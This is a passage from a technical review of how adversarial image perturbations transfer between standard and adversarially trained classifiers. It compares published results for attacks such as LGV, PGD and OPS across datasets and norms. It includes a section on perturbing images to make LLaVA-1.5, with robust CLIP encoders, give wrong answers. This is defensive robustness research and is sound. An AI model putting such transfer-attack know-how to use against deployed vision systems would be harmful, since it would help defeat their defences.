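*Defense That Attacks* offers another explanation. It argues that many models rely on the main parts of an object, so perturbations that disrupt those parts should transfer widely. Maps of the pixels that most influenced a robust DenseNet121 highlighted an ostrich's head, body and legs, while those for the standard version highlighted feathers and patches of background. The argument is plausible for robust targets, but it doesn't explain why transfer to standard targets falls again as the source becomes more robust. A few maps also can't show which changes to an image caused the targets' mistakes. The trade-off between smoothness and gradient similarity therefore explains more of the evidence.

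### Why does LGV work so well from robust sources?

One attack, large geometric vicinity (LGV), seems to make even strongly robust models good sources at a small budget. It keeps training the source at a high learning rate, saves several versions of the network along the way, and attacks those versions. Fenaux and colleagues found that LGV added 85.9 points of error to standard CIFAR-10 targets when it started from the median robust source, while the other eight attacks added 12.7 on average.

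Fenaux and colleagues suggest that the extra training removes the source's robustness, because it does not include adversarial examples. In that case, LGV starts with a robust model but ends up attacking something closer to a standard one. Their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 give some support to this idea:

| Source before LGV's extra training | Error added to standard targets | Error added to robust targets |
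|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.5 points | 3.1 points |
| Least robust of the three robust sources | 46.0 points | 9.3 points |
| Median robust source | 85.9 points | 6.4 points |
| Most robust source | 89.5 points | 3.8 points |

After LGV's extra training, attacks from the most robust source did almost the same damage as attacks from a standard source, on both standard and robust targets. With VNI-FGSM, which doesn't change the source's weights, the most robust source added 26.8 points to standard targets and 15.6 to robust ones. LGV therefore made this source much better at fooling standard models and much worse at fooling robust ones, as expected from its loss of robustness.

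Zhang and colleagues found that LGV can also undo other kinds of special training. When they applied it to CIFAR-10 sources trained with sharpness-aware minimisation and used ordinary training for the extra steps, average transfer success at 4/255 fell from 76.0% to 70.4%. Transfer improved when they used sharpness-aware minimisation for the extra steps as well.

It is less clear why the least robust of the three robust sources kept the most "robust" pattern after LGV. Differences in architecture or original training could be responsible. The change also seems to have been less complete on ImageNet, since LGV from the most robust source added 31.9 points on standard targets, compared with 38.9 from a standard source. Running a white-box attack on the saved networks would directly test how much robustness remained. Until that is done, LGV's results shouldn't count as evidence that robust models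 themselves are good sources for attacking standard ones.

### Which differences remain unexplained?

The table compares the studies on standard targets only. All the attacks used L-infinity budgets. Results are percentage points of added error for Mądry and colleagues, Fenaux and colleagues, and *Defense That Attacks*, and success rates for the other studies.

| Study | Dataset | Training of the robust source | Attack budget | Better source | Standard source | Robust source |
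|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity 8/255 | 8/255 | Standard | 95.2 | 15.5 |
| Fenaux and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Various, from RobustBench (tested at L-infinity 8/255) | 8/255 | Standard | 71.4 | 20.9 |
| Fenaux and colleagues | ImageNet | Various, from RobustBench (tested at L-infinity 4/255) | 4/255 | Standard | 33.2 | 8.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, mild | 4/255 | Robust, narrowly | 55.2% | 57.0% |
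| Zhang and colleagues | ImageNette | L2, mild | 16/255 | Robust | 59.1% | 97.1% |
| Springer and colleagues (targeted) | ImageNet | L2 0.1 | 16/255 | Robust | 43.2% | 72.6% |
| Springer and colleagues (targeted) | ImageNet | L2 1 | 16/255 | Robust, for most targets | 43.2% | 57.4% |
| *Defense That Attacks* | ImageNet | L-infinity 2/255 | 16/255 | Robust | 45.4 | 51.7 |
| Wang and colleagues (PGD) | ImageNet-type | From RobustBench | 16/255 | Robust (different architectures) | 6.2% | 78.5% |

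Robust sources did better in studies that used mild adversarial training, a large attack budget or both. Standard sources did better when the robust models had stronger adversarial training and the attack budget was no larger than 8/255. But the two factors often changed together, along with the attack and the architectures, so we can't tell from the table how much each one contributed.

The robust Swin-B is the hardest case to explain. It withstood white-box PGD at 4/255 on about two-thirds of the pictures, making it far more robust than Springer and colleagues' best sources for convolutional targets. Their curve suggests that such a source should transfer poorly to many standard models. The difference might come from the untargeted attack, which can succeed without closely matching the target's features, or from the Swin architecture. A standard Swin-B attacked with PGD at 16/255 would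 be a much better comparison than the standard ResNet-50.

*Defense That Attacks* is also hard to place on that curve, because an L-infinity radius can't be converted exactly to an L2 radius. Changing every pixel value of an ImageNet image by 2/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of about 3, but the L-infinity limit excludes much shorter perturbations that are concentrated in a few pixels. The white-box results suggest mild robustness but don't give an equivalent L2 radius.

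For robust targets, Springer and colleagues found that more robust sources did better, but Fenaux and colleagues found no consistent relationship. For ten CIFAR-10 sources, ranging from weakly to strongly robust, they compared accuracy under white-box AutoAttack with the damage each source's examples did to other robust models. Across their nine attacks, the correlations were between −0.5 and 0.5. The sources differed in much more than their training radius, which may have hidden an effect that is visible when the architecture stays the same. Going from no robustness to some may also matter more than further increases.

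An experiment could separate most of these causes by training one set of architectures at several radii and attacking every version at 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. It would need both PGD and a stronger transfer attack, since the choice of attack can greatly change how useful a robust source appears. It would also need people to label a sample of the images at the largest budget.

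## Do robust models share weaknesses with one another?

Robust models trained against the same kind of perturbation share some, but far from all, of their weaknesses. The highest figure so far came from Mądry and colleagues, whose robust source model was a copy of the target trained from different starting weights. Models from different developers are a harder test because their architectures and training recipes differ.

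Wang and colleagues tested four robust ImageNet models from RobustBench: a ResNet-50, a ConvNeXt-B (a newer convolutional network) and two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-B. They again used plain PGD at 4/255 on 500 images. The table gives success rates, with normalised transfer in brackets.

| Source | ResNet-50 target | ConvNeXt-B target | ViT-B target | Swin-B target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32.2% (white-box) | 1.4% (0.10) | 8.4% (0.20) | 3.6% (0.11) |
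| ConvNeXt-B | 6.8% (0.21) | 14.2% (white-box) | 7.4% (0.18) | 5.0% (0.15) |
| ViT-B | 7.4% (0.23) | 1.6% (0.11) | 42.0% (white-box) | 5.4% (0.17) |
| Swin-B | 7.0% (0.22) | 2.2% (0.15) | 13.6% (0.32) | 32.4% (white-box) |

The transfer success rates run from 7 pictures out of 500 to 68, but much of that spread comes from how hard each target is to fool at all. Three of the pairs show this:

$$\text{Swin-B to ViT-B: } \frac{13.6}{42.0} \approx 0.32 \qquad \text{ConvNeXt-B to ResNet-50: } \frac{6.8}{32.2} \approx 0.21 \qquad \text{ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt-B: } \frac{1.4}{14.2} \approx 0.10$$

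The last two are the same pair of models with the roles swapped. Their raw rates differ by a factor of almost five and their normalised rates by a factor of two. Across all twelve pairs, normalised transfer averages 0.18.

These rates are low, but examples from the three other robust architectures still fooled the robust ResNet-50 on about 7% of pictures, compared with 0.4% for examples from the standard ResNet-50. For this target, sharing the same kind of training mattered far more than sharing an architecture.

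Wang and colleagues also tried OPS, their most successful specialised transfer attack on standard models. Between robust models it averaged 5.9%, against 5.8% for PGD. They take this as a sign that the transfer comes from what the models share rather than from attack design. But at a budget of 16/255, OPS averaged 48.5% and PGD 37.2%, so attack design matters when the budget is large.

Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, found another technique that helps only with standard sources. They stopped training a standard CIFAR-10 network early and used it as the source. A multi-step attack on this source reduced a separately trained network of the same design to 2.2% accuracy, compared with 22.4% when the source was fully trained. Stopping early gave no such benefit between two networks with single-step adversarial training, which did resist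 multi-step attacks. Miller and Vosoughi link the benefit in standard networks to lower curvature in the loss. Adversarial training already lowers curvature, which may be why stopping early didn't help there.

### How do sensitivity maps compare models?

Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether robust models are sensitive to the same changes, apart from whether attacks succeed. They built a sensitivity map for each model and picture in four steps:

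1. Compute the loss gradient $g$ at the unmodified picture, with one entry for each colour value of each pixel.
2. Replace every entry whose size is at most a threshold $\tau = 10^{-5}$ with 0.
3. Replace every remaining entry with +1 or −1, according to its sign.
4. Compare two models' maps by cosine similarity and average the result over 100 pictures.

For maps made only of 0, +1 and −1, the cosine has a simple form:

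$$\text{similarity} = \frac{(\text{entries with the same sign}) - (\text{entries with opposite signs})}{\sqrt{n_1 n_2}}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of non-zero entries in the two maps. Suppose one map has 40,000 non-zero entries and the other has 10,000. They overlap on 5,000, with the same sign on 4,000 and opposite signs on 1,000. The similarity is 3,000 divided by 20,000, or 0.15.

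Similarity was close to zero between standard models and between standard and robust models, but positive for every pair of robust models. Normalised transfer followed the same pattern. The robust models' maps concentrated on the main object in the picture, while the standard models' maps looked like scattered noise.

A positive score means that two models tend to agree on whether a pixel should get brighter or darker to raise the loss, which is the information an L-infinity attack uses. Relying on the same part of a picture, such as a dog, is not enough to produce a positive score, because if the signs of these changes were unrelated between the models, agreements and disagreements would cancel out.

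The maps can't fully explain transfer. Their similarity is the same in both directions, but normalised transfer was 0.32 from Swin-B to ViT-B and 0.17 from ViT-B to Swin-B. The fixed threshold also mixes sensitivity with confidence, because the loss gradient shrinks as a model's confidence in the correct label rises.

Models can share weaknesses even when their score is near zero. The maps of standard models barely agree, yet OPS had a 14.3% success rate between them at 4/255. OPS averages gradients over altered versions of the image, which may reveal common directions that are hard to see in a single noisy gradient.

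### Does the pattern hold inside a vision-language model?

Wang and colleagues repeated the test with LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures. Its image encoder turns the picture into numbers, which a language model processes along with the question. They kept the language model fixed and swapped the encoder, using standard CLIP and three robust encoders, FARE, TeCoA and SimCLIP. The attack changed only the picture, by up to 4/255, to try to make the answer wrong.

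| Source encoder | CLIP (standard) target | FARE target | TeCoA target | SimCLIP target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (standard) | 35.0% (white-box) | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 2.2% | 13.8% (white-box) | 7.0% | 11.6% |
| TeCoA | 0.8% | 6.4% | 13.8% (white-box) | 6.2% |
| SimCLIP | 2.4% | 11.8% | 6.0% | 12.8% (white-box) |

Normalised transfer between the robust encoders runs from 0.43 to 0.91, well above the range for the classifiers. But the encoders have much more in common than the classifiers do. All three have the same architecture, and FARE and SimCLIP, the pair with the highest transfer, are both versions of CLIP adversarially fine-tuned without labels. Starting from CLIP can't be the whole cause of the high transfer, since attacks made on CLIP itself almost never fooled the robust encoders.

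The white-box attack may also have been too weak, which would inflate the ratios. It fooled even the standard CLIP system on only 35.0% of pictures. At 16/255, examples made on TeCoA fooled the SimCLIP system on 34.8%, more than the white-box attack's 33.2%. The test therefore confirms the contrast between standard and robust sources but only roughly measures how much the robust encoders' weaknesses overlap.

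### Do more robust sources do better against robust targets?

Fenaux and colleagues drew ten source models from a ranking of 68 robust CIFAR-10 models, one at random from each tenth. They found correlations of −0.5 to 0.5 between a source's robustness and the damage to robust targets, and they conclude that the source's robustness is not a significant factor.

Ten sources are too few to support that conclusion. A measured correlation of 0.5 in a sample of ten has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.9. The result rules out a tight relationship for their nine attacks, but not a moderate one.

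Their comparison of the least robust, median and most robust source models suggests a moderate relationship between source robustness and attack transfer that levels off. The table averages the five attacks that were most damaging when generated on the median source: VNI-FGSM, PGN, Admix, AutoAttack and OPS.

| Error added to robust targets | Least robust source | Median source | Most robust source |
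|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 9.7 points | 14.3 points | 13.4 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 4.9 points | 7.0 points | 7.0 points |

For each of these attacks on each dataset, the least robust source did the least damage. The median and most robust sources did about equal damage. With only three sources per dataset, differences in architecture could have produced this pattern, but it fits the rise that Springer and colleagues found when they kept the architecture fixed.

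A well-known comparison of two training methods is easy to misread on this point. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced TRADES, which trains a network $f$ on

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\left[L(f(x), y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{x'} L(f(x), f(x'))\right]$$

The first term of the TRADES loss rewards correct answers on unmodified images. The second penalises any difference between the network's output for an image and its output for the worst perturbed version $x'$ within the training radius. Zhang, Xing and colleagues compared a TRADES network with one of the same wide architecture trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues. The attack was 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation radius of about 8/255.

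| Target | Clean accuracy | Under attack from a standard source | Under attack from the other robust network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained by Mądry and colleagues' method | 85.5% | 84.4% | 66.0% |
| TRADES | 88.6% | 87.6% | 70.1% |

Zhang, Xing and colleagues say that TRADES networks produce stronger transferred attacks than standard ones, and the first row supports this (19.5 points of damage compared with 1.1). The 66.0% and 70.1% figures don't show that TRADES is also the better of the two robust sources, because the target changes along with the source and most of the gap was there before any attack. The damage was 19.5 points in one direction and 18.5 in the other.

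A white-box attack left the TRADES network with 49.1% accuracy, so the attack from the other robust network did about 47% of the white-box damage. This share falls between the two that Mądry and colleagues found for the same target, 62% for an attack from a copy and 41% for one from a narrower network. Changing the robust training method seems to weaken a transferred attack about as much as changing the network's width, although the two papers used slightly different attacks.

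### Do robust models learn the same features?

If adversarial training leaves only a limited set of features for a network to use, different networks should end up with similar ones. Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, argue for this. They compared networks by centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 that is high when two networks agree about which pictures resemble each other:

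$$\mathrm{CKA}(R, R') = \frac{\|R'^\top R\|_F^2}{\|R^\top R\|_F \, \|R'^\top R'\|_F}$$

Each row of $R$ holds one network's internal responses to a picture, and the same row of $R'$ holds the other network's responses to that picture. Each column of both matrices has mean zero. The norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

Two networks can score highly on ordinary photographs while using different features, because features tend to occur together. One network may recognise dogs by their fur and another by their ears, but dogs have both. Jones and colleagues therefore used image inversion, altering a picture of another class until a network responded as it did to a picture of a dog. The altered picture contained the dog features that this network used, without the others that usually come with them. They then ran a second network on the altered picture.

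According to Jones's summary, nine standard ImageNet architectures had an average similarity of 0.67 on ordinary images, measured by centered kernel alignment (CKA). On inverted images, the similarity was much lower, but it rose as the networks became more robust.

In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) repeated the work with three more similarity measures and two more datasets, CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. For inverted pictures, robust networks were more alike on every dataset. For ordinary pictures, similarity clearly rose with robustness only on the full ImageNet. The networks' predictions for ordinary pictures agreed less often as robustness increased, and small differences in accuracy were not enough to explain this.

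Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreement to the last layer, which turns a network's internal features into a label. When they replaced this layer in the robust ImageNet networks and trained only the new layer on ordinary pictures, the networks agreed with one another more often than either the original robust networks or standard ones did. If robust models have similar features but different final layers, that would help explain why they share only some of their weaknesses. A perturbation could disturb the same features in two networks but change the label in only one.

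However, inversion is very close to a transferred attack. It changes a picture of one class until a source network treats it as another, with no limit on the size of the change, and then tests a second network on the result. High similarity on inverted pictures is therefore partly the same finding as the transfer of attacks between robust models, and can't count as an independent cause of that transfer. Inverted pictures from robust networks also contain parts of the target picture that people can recognise, so two networks may respond alike because both detect those parts.

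In *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, Cianfarani, Zhao and colleagues (2022) made adversarial examples on one wide CIFAR-10 network, the source, and used centered kernel alignment (CKA) to compare its responses with a target network's, layer by layer. When both networks had the same kind of training, standard or robust, their early layers responded similarly and their later layers less so. When the source was robust and the target standard, similarity dropped right after the first layer.

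This result is weaker evidence for shared features than it looks. In the same paper, a robust network responded almost identically to an image and its adversarial version until about the last ten layers. High similarity in the early layers may therefore show only that two robust networks respond similarly to the original image, since the perturbation adds very little there. Subtracting each network's response to the original image would isolate the effect of the attack. Cianfarani and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons reveal correlations, not causes.

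### Could shared data or hard pictures explain the transfer?

Shared training data may contribute to the weaknesses that robust ImageNet models have in common, but it can't be the only cause. Robust and standard models mostly learn from the same photographs, yet attacks made on standard models rarely fool robust ones.

*Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) gives some evidence that robust models can have features in common even when they are trained on different data. It measures whether one network ignores the same input changes as another. Adversarial training raised this score between different architectures trained on CIFAR-10. It also raised the score substantially, at every layer, between a network trained on CIFAR-10 and one trained on CIFAR-100, which has different classes. The measure does not involve attacks, so the results support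 the idea of common features but do not show that weaknesses transfer between the networks.

Another possibility is that some pictures lie so close to the border between two classes that almost any disturbance makes a competent model misclassify them. Every robust model would then fail on the same pictures, whatever the source model had learned. Results on handwritten digits fit this account well. Zhang, Xing and colleagues attacked two robust digit networks with a perturbation budget of 0.3, using both standard and robust source models. The type of source made no visible difference. Accuracy fell by 1.8 to 2.0 points in all four cases, more than half of the roughly 3.4 points lost to a white-box attack.

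On photographs, the choice of source model matters a great deal. Examples from the standard ResNet-50 fooled the robust ResNet-50 on 2 pictures, while examples from other robust models fooled it on 34 to 37. If the robust ResNet-50 failed only on pictures that any disturbance would make it misclassify, both kinds of source should have fooled it about equally often. The targeted attacks of Springer and colleagues also suggest that the failures aren't limited to borderline pictures, since a borderline picture might slip into a neighbouring class but would seldom slip into one that the attacker picked in advance.

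A mixed account is still possible, and seems the most likely. Robust models share some directions of weakness, but a transferred perturbation follows those directions imperfectly and so succeeds mainly on pictures that were already near a border. Several tests could show how much each part contributes:

- For every picture, find the smallest white-box perturbation that fools the target, and compare transfer from robust and standard sources among pictures with similar values. Any difference that remains can't come from hard pictures.
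- Train robust models on separate halves of a dataset. If transfer between the halves is as strong as transfer within one half, the models do not need to have seen the same photographs.
- Find the white-box budget that fools the target as often as a transferred attack at 4/255 does. This would show how well the perturbation is aimed, with less influence from how many borderline pictures the test set contains.

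### Is "shared vulnerability" too strong a phrase?

By Wang and colleagues' figures, an attack on one robust classifier fails against another on about 94% of pictures at a perturbation budget of 4/255. Someone who runs such a classifier could reasonably call this protection, despite the paper's subtitle, "One Breach Exposes the Family".

Their normalised transfer measure allows for the target's own robustness. On that measure, robust models share far more with one another than with standard models. But the average is 0.18, so a transferred attack achieves less than a fifth of what a white-box attack does. Standard models score only a little lower against a strong attack, since the 14.3% for OPS would normalise to about 0.14 if white-box attacks fool those targets on nearly every picture. Robust models therefore seem to share only some of their weaknesses.

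Wang and colleagues also predict that better attacks will expose more of the overlap. At a perturbation size of 16/255, normalised transfer between the four classifiers rises to an average of 0.43, though some pictures may no longer clearly show their original class. Their main support comes from purifiers, programs meant to clean a picture before a standard classifier processes it. An attack made through one purifier at 4/255 fooled systems with eight other purifiers on 58.0% to 96.2% of pictures.

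However, all of those systems used the same standard ResNet-50 behind the purifier, so the attacker already had the gradients of the part that chooses the label. Wang and colleagues reply that these gradients alone are not enough, because attacks made through a simple blurring filter failed against most of the stronger purifiers. Their reply is fair for purifiers, but robust classifiers do not share such a component, and the prediction for them remains untested.

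The paper also warns that switching at random between defences may fail to protect a system, and the figures for the four classifiers allow a rough check. Suppose a service picks one of the four at random for each picture, and an attacker makes every example on a single one of them. The attacker does best by using ViT-B, which gives an average success rate of 14.1%. If the service always used ViT-B, the rate would be 42.0%, so switching is safer than relying on a weak model. But it is only about as safe as always using ConvNeXt-B, which a white-box attack fools on 14.2% of pictures, and an attacker who worked on all four models at once would probably do better than 14.1%.

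## Do attacks pass between robust models trained against different perturbations?

Attacks probably do pass between these models to some extent, but no study seems to have measured this fully. Much of the research that looks relevant tests whether a model trained against one kind of perturbation resists white-box attacks of another kind. Researchers call this the transfer of robustness, and it involves only one model, whereas the transfer of examples involves making an image to fool one model, such as an L-infinity-trained one, and testing it on another, such as an L2-trained one. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) studies the transfer of robustness and uses only white-box attacks.

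The two are connected because white-box results cap the damage that a transferred attack can do. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of perturbations the attacker may use, $\delta_s$ the one found on the source, and $f_t$ the target. Then

$$\Pr\left[f_t(x+\delta_s)\neq y\right] \;\le\; \Pr\left[f_t(x+\delta)\neq y \text{ for some } \delta\in\mathcal{S}\right]$$

The left side is the error under the transferred attack, and the right side is the error under the best possible white-box attack. The inequality holds because $\delta_s$ is in $\mathcal{S}$. If a target keeps 60% accuracy under the best L2 attack of size 0.5, no L2 attack of that size can push it below 60%, whichever model it was made on.

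The attacker uses the set $\mathcal{S}$, which need not match the set used to train either model. For example, Springer and colleagues made L-infinity attacks on L2-trained sources. Experiments that aim to account fully for transfer therefore have to vary the source's training, the target's training and the attack.

The cap is accurate only if the white-box attack used to estimate it is strong. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained a network for handwritten digits against L-infinity perturbations of 0.3. It seemed to resist L1 and L2 attacks that follow the gradient, but attacks that use only the network's answers broke it. Like the robust digit network of Mądry and colleagues, it had learned to ignore dark pixels until their brightness passed a threshold. An L2 attack can push a few pixels past the threshold, but the gradient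 there is zero and doesn't show which ones to push. With all the attacks combined, the network kept only 11.3% accuracy at an L2 limit of 2, so gradient attacks alone would have set the cap far too low.

### How different are the perturbations?

For an image with $d$ pixel values, a perturbation with an L-infinity limit of $\epsilon$ can have an L2 norm of up to $\sqrt{d}\,\epsilon$. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) uses this standard inequality to convert between norms. For a CIFAR-10 image and a limit of 8/255, the maximum is $\sqrt{3072}\times 8/255 \approx 1.74$, about 3.5 times the usual L2 radius of 0.5. The table gives the maximum perturbation size that each common limit allows under the other norms.

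| Limit on CIFAR-10 | Largest change to one value | Largest L2 length | Largest L1 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity 8/255 | 8/255 | 1.74 | 96.4 |
| L2 0.5 | 127/255 | 0.5 | 27.7 |
| L1 12 | 255/255 | 3.46 | 12 |

None of the three perturbation sets contains another, although an L2 attack that spreads its change evenly across all values can change each one by at most 2.3/255, well within the L-infinity limit.

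Other choices of perturbation size can make one threat model redundant. *S2O* (2026), which proposes an addition to adversarial training, tests CIFAR-10 networks against L-infinity 2/255, L2 0.5 and L1 12 together. An L-infinity perturbation of 2/255 has an L2 norm of at most about 0.43, so the L2 limit already allows all of them. The paper's second test pairs L-infinity 8/255 with L2 1.5, which are much more evenly matched.

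Resistance to both extremes gives some protection against L2 attacks as well. Suppose a linear classifier's score for the correct class leads by a margin $m$, and let $g$ be the gradient of that lead. An L1 attack of size $\epsilon_1$ can reduce the lead by at most $\epsilon_1 \max_i|g_i|$, and an L-infinity attack of size $\epsilon_\infty$ by at most $\epsilon_\infty \sum_i|g_i|$. If both attacks fail, then

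$$\|g\|_2^2 \;\le\; \max_i|g_i| \,\sum_i|g_i| \;<\; \frac{m^2}{\epsilon_1\epsilon_\infty}$$

An L2 attack reduces the lead by at most $\epsilon_2\|g\|_2$, so it must also fail if $\epsilon_2$ is no larger than $\sqrt{\epsilon_1\epsilon_\infty}$. For the limits in the table, this bound is about 0.61, so L2 attacks at the usual radius of 0.5 must fail.

Croce and Hein (2022) use a geometric version of this result in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*. They trained networks on only L1 and L-infinity attacks, and these networks resisted L2 attacks about as well as networks trained on all three. The geometric argument is exact only for linear classifiers, but it seems to work fairly well for deep networks.

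### Can two models be vulnerable to each other's perturbations without sharing attacks?

Tramèr and Boneh prove that resistance to one kind of perturbation can rule out resistance to another. Their proof uses data like that in the earlier cat and truck example, where one strong feature averages 1 for cats and 100 weak features average 0.2 each. Suppose the attacker may use either an L-infinity perturbation of 0.4 or an L1 perturbation of 2. The L-infinity perturbation can turn all of a cat's weak features into those of a truck, and the L1 perturbation can do the same to the strong feature.

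A picture with the strong feature of a cat and the weak features of a truck could be a cat after the L-infinity attack or a truck after the L1 attack, and nothing in the picture shows which. Any classifier must get one of these cases wrong, so none can do better than guessing when its accuracy is averaged over the two attacks.

Two simple models illustrate the effect on transfer. In both, a negative score means "truck". One uses only the strong feature and gives an average cat a score of 1. The other adds up the weak features and gives an average cat a score of 20.

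| Attack on an average cat | Made on | Strong-feature model | Weak-feature model |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity 0.4 | Strong-feature model | 0.6 | 20 |
| L-infinity 0.4 | Weak-feature model | 1 | −20 |
| L1 2 | Strong-feature model | −1 | 20 |
| L1 2 | Weak-feature model | 1 | 18 |

The right kind of white-box attack fools each model, but attacks made on one have no effect on the other. The cap on transfer can therefore be high while transfer is zero, so poor white-box robustness across norms does not imply that examples will transfer between the models.

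Real networks overlap more than these two. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network against L-infinity attacks of size 4/255 and L1 attacks of size 7.8, using whichever was worse for each picture. It kept 61.1% accuracy when the attacker could choose between them. A network trained only on L1 attacks kept 66.2% against L1 alone, about five points more, so some features evidently withstand both kinds of attack.

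### How high are the caps for real networks?

Croce and Hein trained the same small CIFAR-10 network, a PreAct ResNet-18, against each of three norms in turn and attacked each version under all three. The table shows accuracy under these white-box attacks. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack.

| Trained against | Clean | L-infinity 8/255 | L2 0.5 | L1 12 | All three |
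|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| L2 | 88.9% | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% | 20.9% |
| L1 | 85.9% | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% | 22.1% |

L2 attacks of size 0.5 can lower the accuracy of any of these networks by at most about 24 points, whichever model they come from, so transfer can have only a limited effect. The maximum drop is much larger for L-infinity attacks on the L2-trained network (62 points) and L1 attacks on the L-infinity-trained one (78 points). If examples transfer readily between models with different training, it should be easiest to see in these two cases.

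*Auto-ART* (2026), which presents a system for automated robustness testing, describes models trained only at L-infinity 8/255 as "catastrophically vulnerable to other norms". That description fits the L1 result but not the L2 result, where the L-infinity-trained network kept 59.7% accuracy, nine points less than the network trained against L2 attacks.

The last column also suggests that different attacks tend to succeed on the same pictures. The L2-trained network classified 27.3% of pictures correctly under L-infinity attack and 25.3% under L1 attack. If these results were independent, only about 7% of pictures would survive both attacks, but 20.9% survived all three. The pictures that fail under several attacks are probably those near a class border, which may account for part of the transfer between any two robust models.

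Reported robustness to several attacks depends on how a paper defines it. *Generalist++* (2025), which presents a training method for this kind of robustness, reports a "union" figure that is the average of accuracy under L-infinity and L2 attacks. By that definition, the L-infinity-trained network above would score 53.9%, although its accuracy would be at most 48.1% against an attacker free to choose between the two.

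### Is L2 training the better all-round choice?

Kang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them with 32 targeted attacks of five types: L-infinity, L2, L1, elastic attacks that bend the picture slightly, and attacks that change the numbers JPEG uses to store a picture. Each type had six or seven sizes. Compared with L-infinity training, L2 training gave slightly lower accuracy against L-infinity attacks and higher accuracy against all the others.

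The drop was much larger on Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 networks, where L2 training lowered accuracy against L-infinity attacks by 21 points. The L2 radius probably explains much of the difference. The usual CIFAR-10 radius of 0.5 is only 29% of the maximum L2 length of an L-infinity attack of size 8/255. In Kang and colleagues' comparison, the corresponding figure was about 77%.

Croce and Hein tested a pair of ImageNet networks that falls in between. Both were ResNet-50s from the same developers, and the L2 training radius of 3 was about half the greatest L2 length of an L-infinity attack of size 4/255. Against L-infinity attacks, the L2-trained network kept 25.0% accuracy and the L-infinity-trained network kept 29.8%. The L2-trained network did far better against L2 attacks of size 2 (40.5% vs. 17.7%) and L1 attacks of size 255 (14.0% vs. 0.0%). These studies also differ in data and attacks,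 but the disadvantage of L2-trained networks against L-infinity attacks does seem to shrink as their training radius grows.

Architecture also affects how well a model resists types of attack it wasn't trained against. DeiT-S, a small vision transformer trained against L-infinity attacks, kept 40.1% accuracy under the same L2 attack, almost as much as the L2-trained ResNet-50.

### What about rotations, bending and weather?

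Robustness carries over unevenly between norm-limited attacks and other kinds. In Croce and Hein's tests, L-infinity training raised a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under an elastic attack from 0.2% to 59.4%. But when Kang and colleagues trained networks on the larger elastic attacks, accuracy fell against every other type of attack. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) found a similar asymmetry across 21 attacks on CIFAR-10. Training against norm-limited attacks helped with most "semantic" attacks, a group that includes natural-looking corruptions, but training on most semantic attacks tended to reduce robustness to norm-limited ones.

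Rotations and shifts are an exception, because training against them barely helps against L-infinity attacks, and vice versa. Tramèr and Boneh tested CIFAR-10 networks on rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to three pixels. The L-infinity-trained network had about 9% accuracy on these, compared with 5.9% for a standard network. The network trained on rotations and shifts had 0% accuracy against L-infinity attacks of size 4/255.

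An attacker can also combine rotations with L-infinity perturbations. A network trained on both kept 65.7% accuracy when the attacker had to choose one, but 56.0% when the attacker could combine a smaller rotation with a smaller L-infinity perturbation. Combining L-infinity and L1 attacks lowered accuracy much less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. Tramèr and Boneh had predicted this from linear models, where combining two norm-limited attacks gives the attacker no advantage.

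Defences against many attacks at once remain weak. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths. Every model did worse than random guessing against its worst attack. This result depends partly on how strong the strongest attacks were, but it means the cap was very high for at least one attack on each model.

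### Does brief fine-tuning point to shared features?

Croce and Hein also took finished robust networks and continued adversarial training for a short time against a different norm. Three passes through the training data were enough to change a large CIFAR-10 network substantially:

| WideResNet-70-16 | L-infinity 8/255 | L2 0.5 | L1 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against L-infinity | 65.6% | 66.9% | 8.1% |
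| Then fine-tuned against L2 | 47.4% | 80.0% | 34.0% |
| Then fine-tuned against L1 instead | 33.9% | 74.7% | 70.2% |

The 80.0% is close to the 81.7% reached by a network of the same design trained against L2 attacks from the start. On ImageNet, one pass raised a transformer's accuracy under L1 attack from 2.7% to 33.9%. Briefly fine-tuning a standard network worked poorly, at least when the goal was robustness to all three norms at once.

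One explanation is that a robust network already has most of the features it needs for another norm, and fine-tuning mainly changes how much it relies on each. Networks trained differently would then respond to many of the same features, and some attacks should pass between them. But fine-tuning adjusts every layer, so it may also build new features quickly. L-infinity robustness fell from 65.6% to 33.9%, which shows that the networks' weaknesses can change a great deal in three passes. Croce and Hein did not test whether attacks made on the original network still fooled the fine-tuned ones.

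### What do direct tests of finished examples show?

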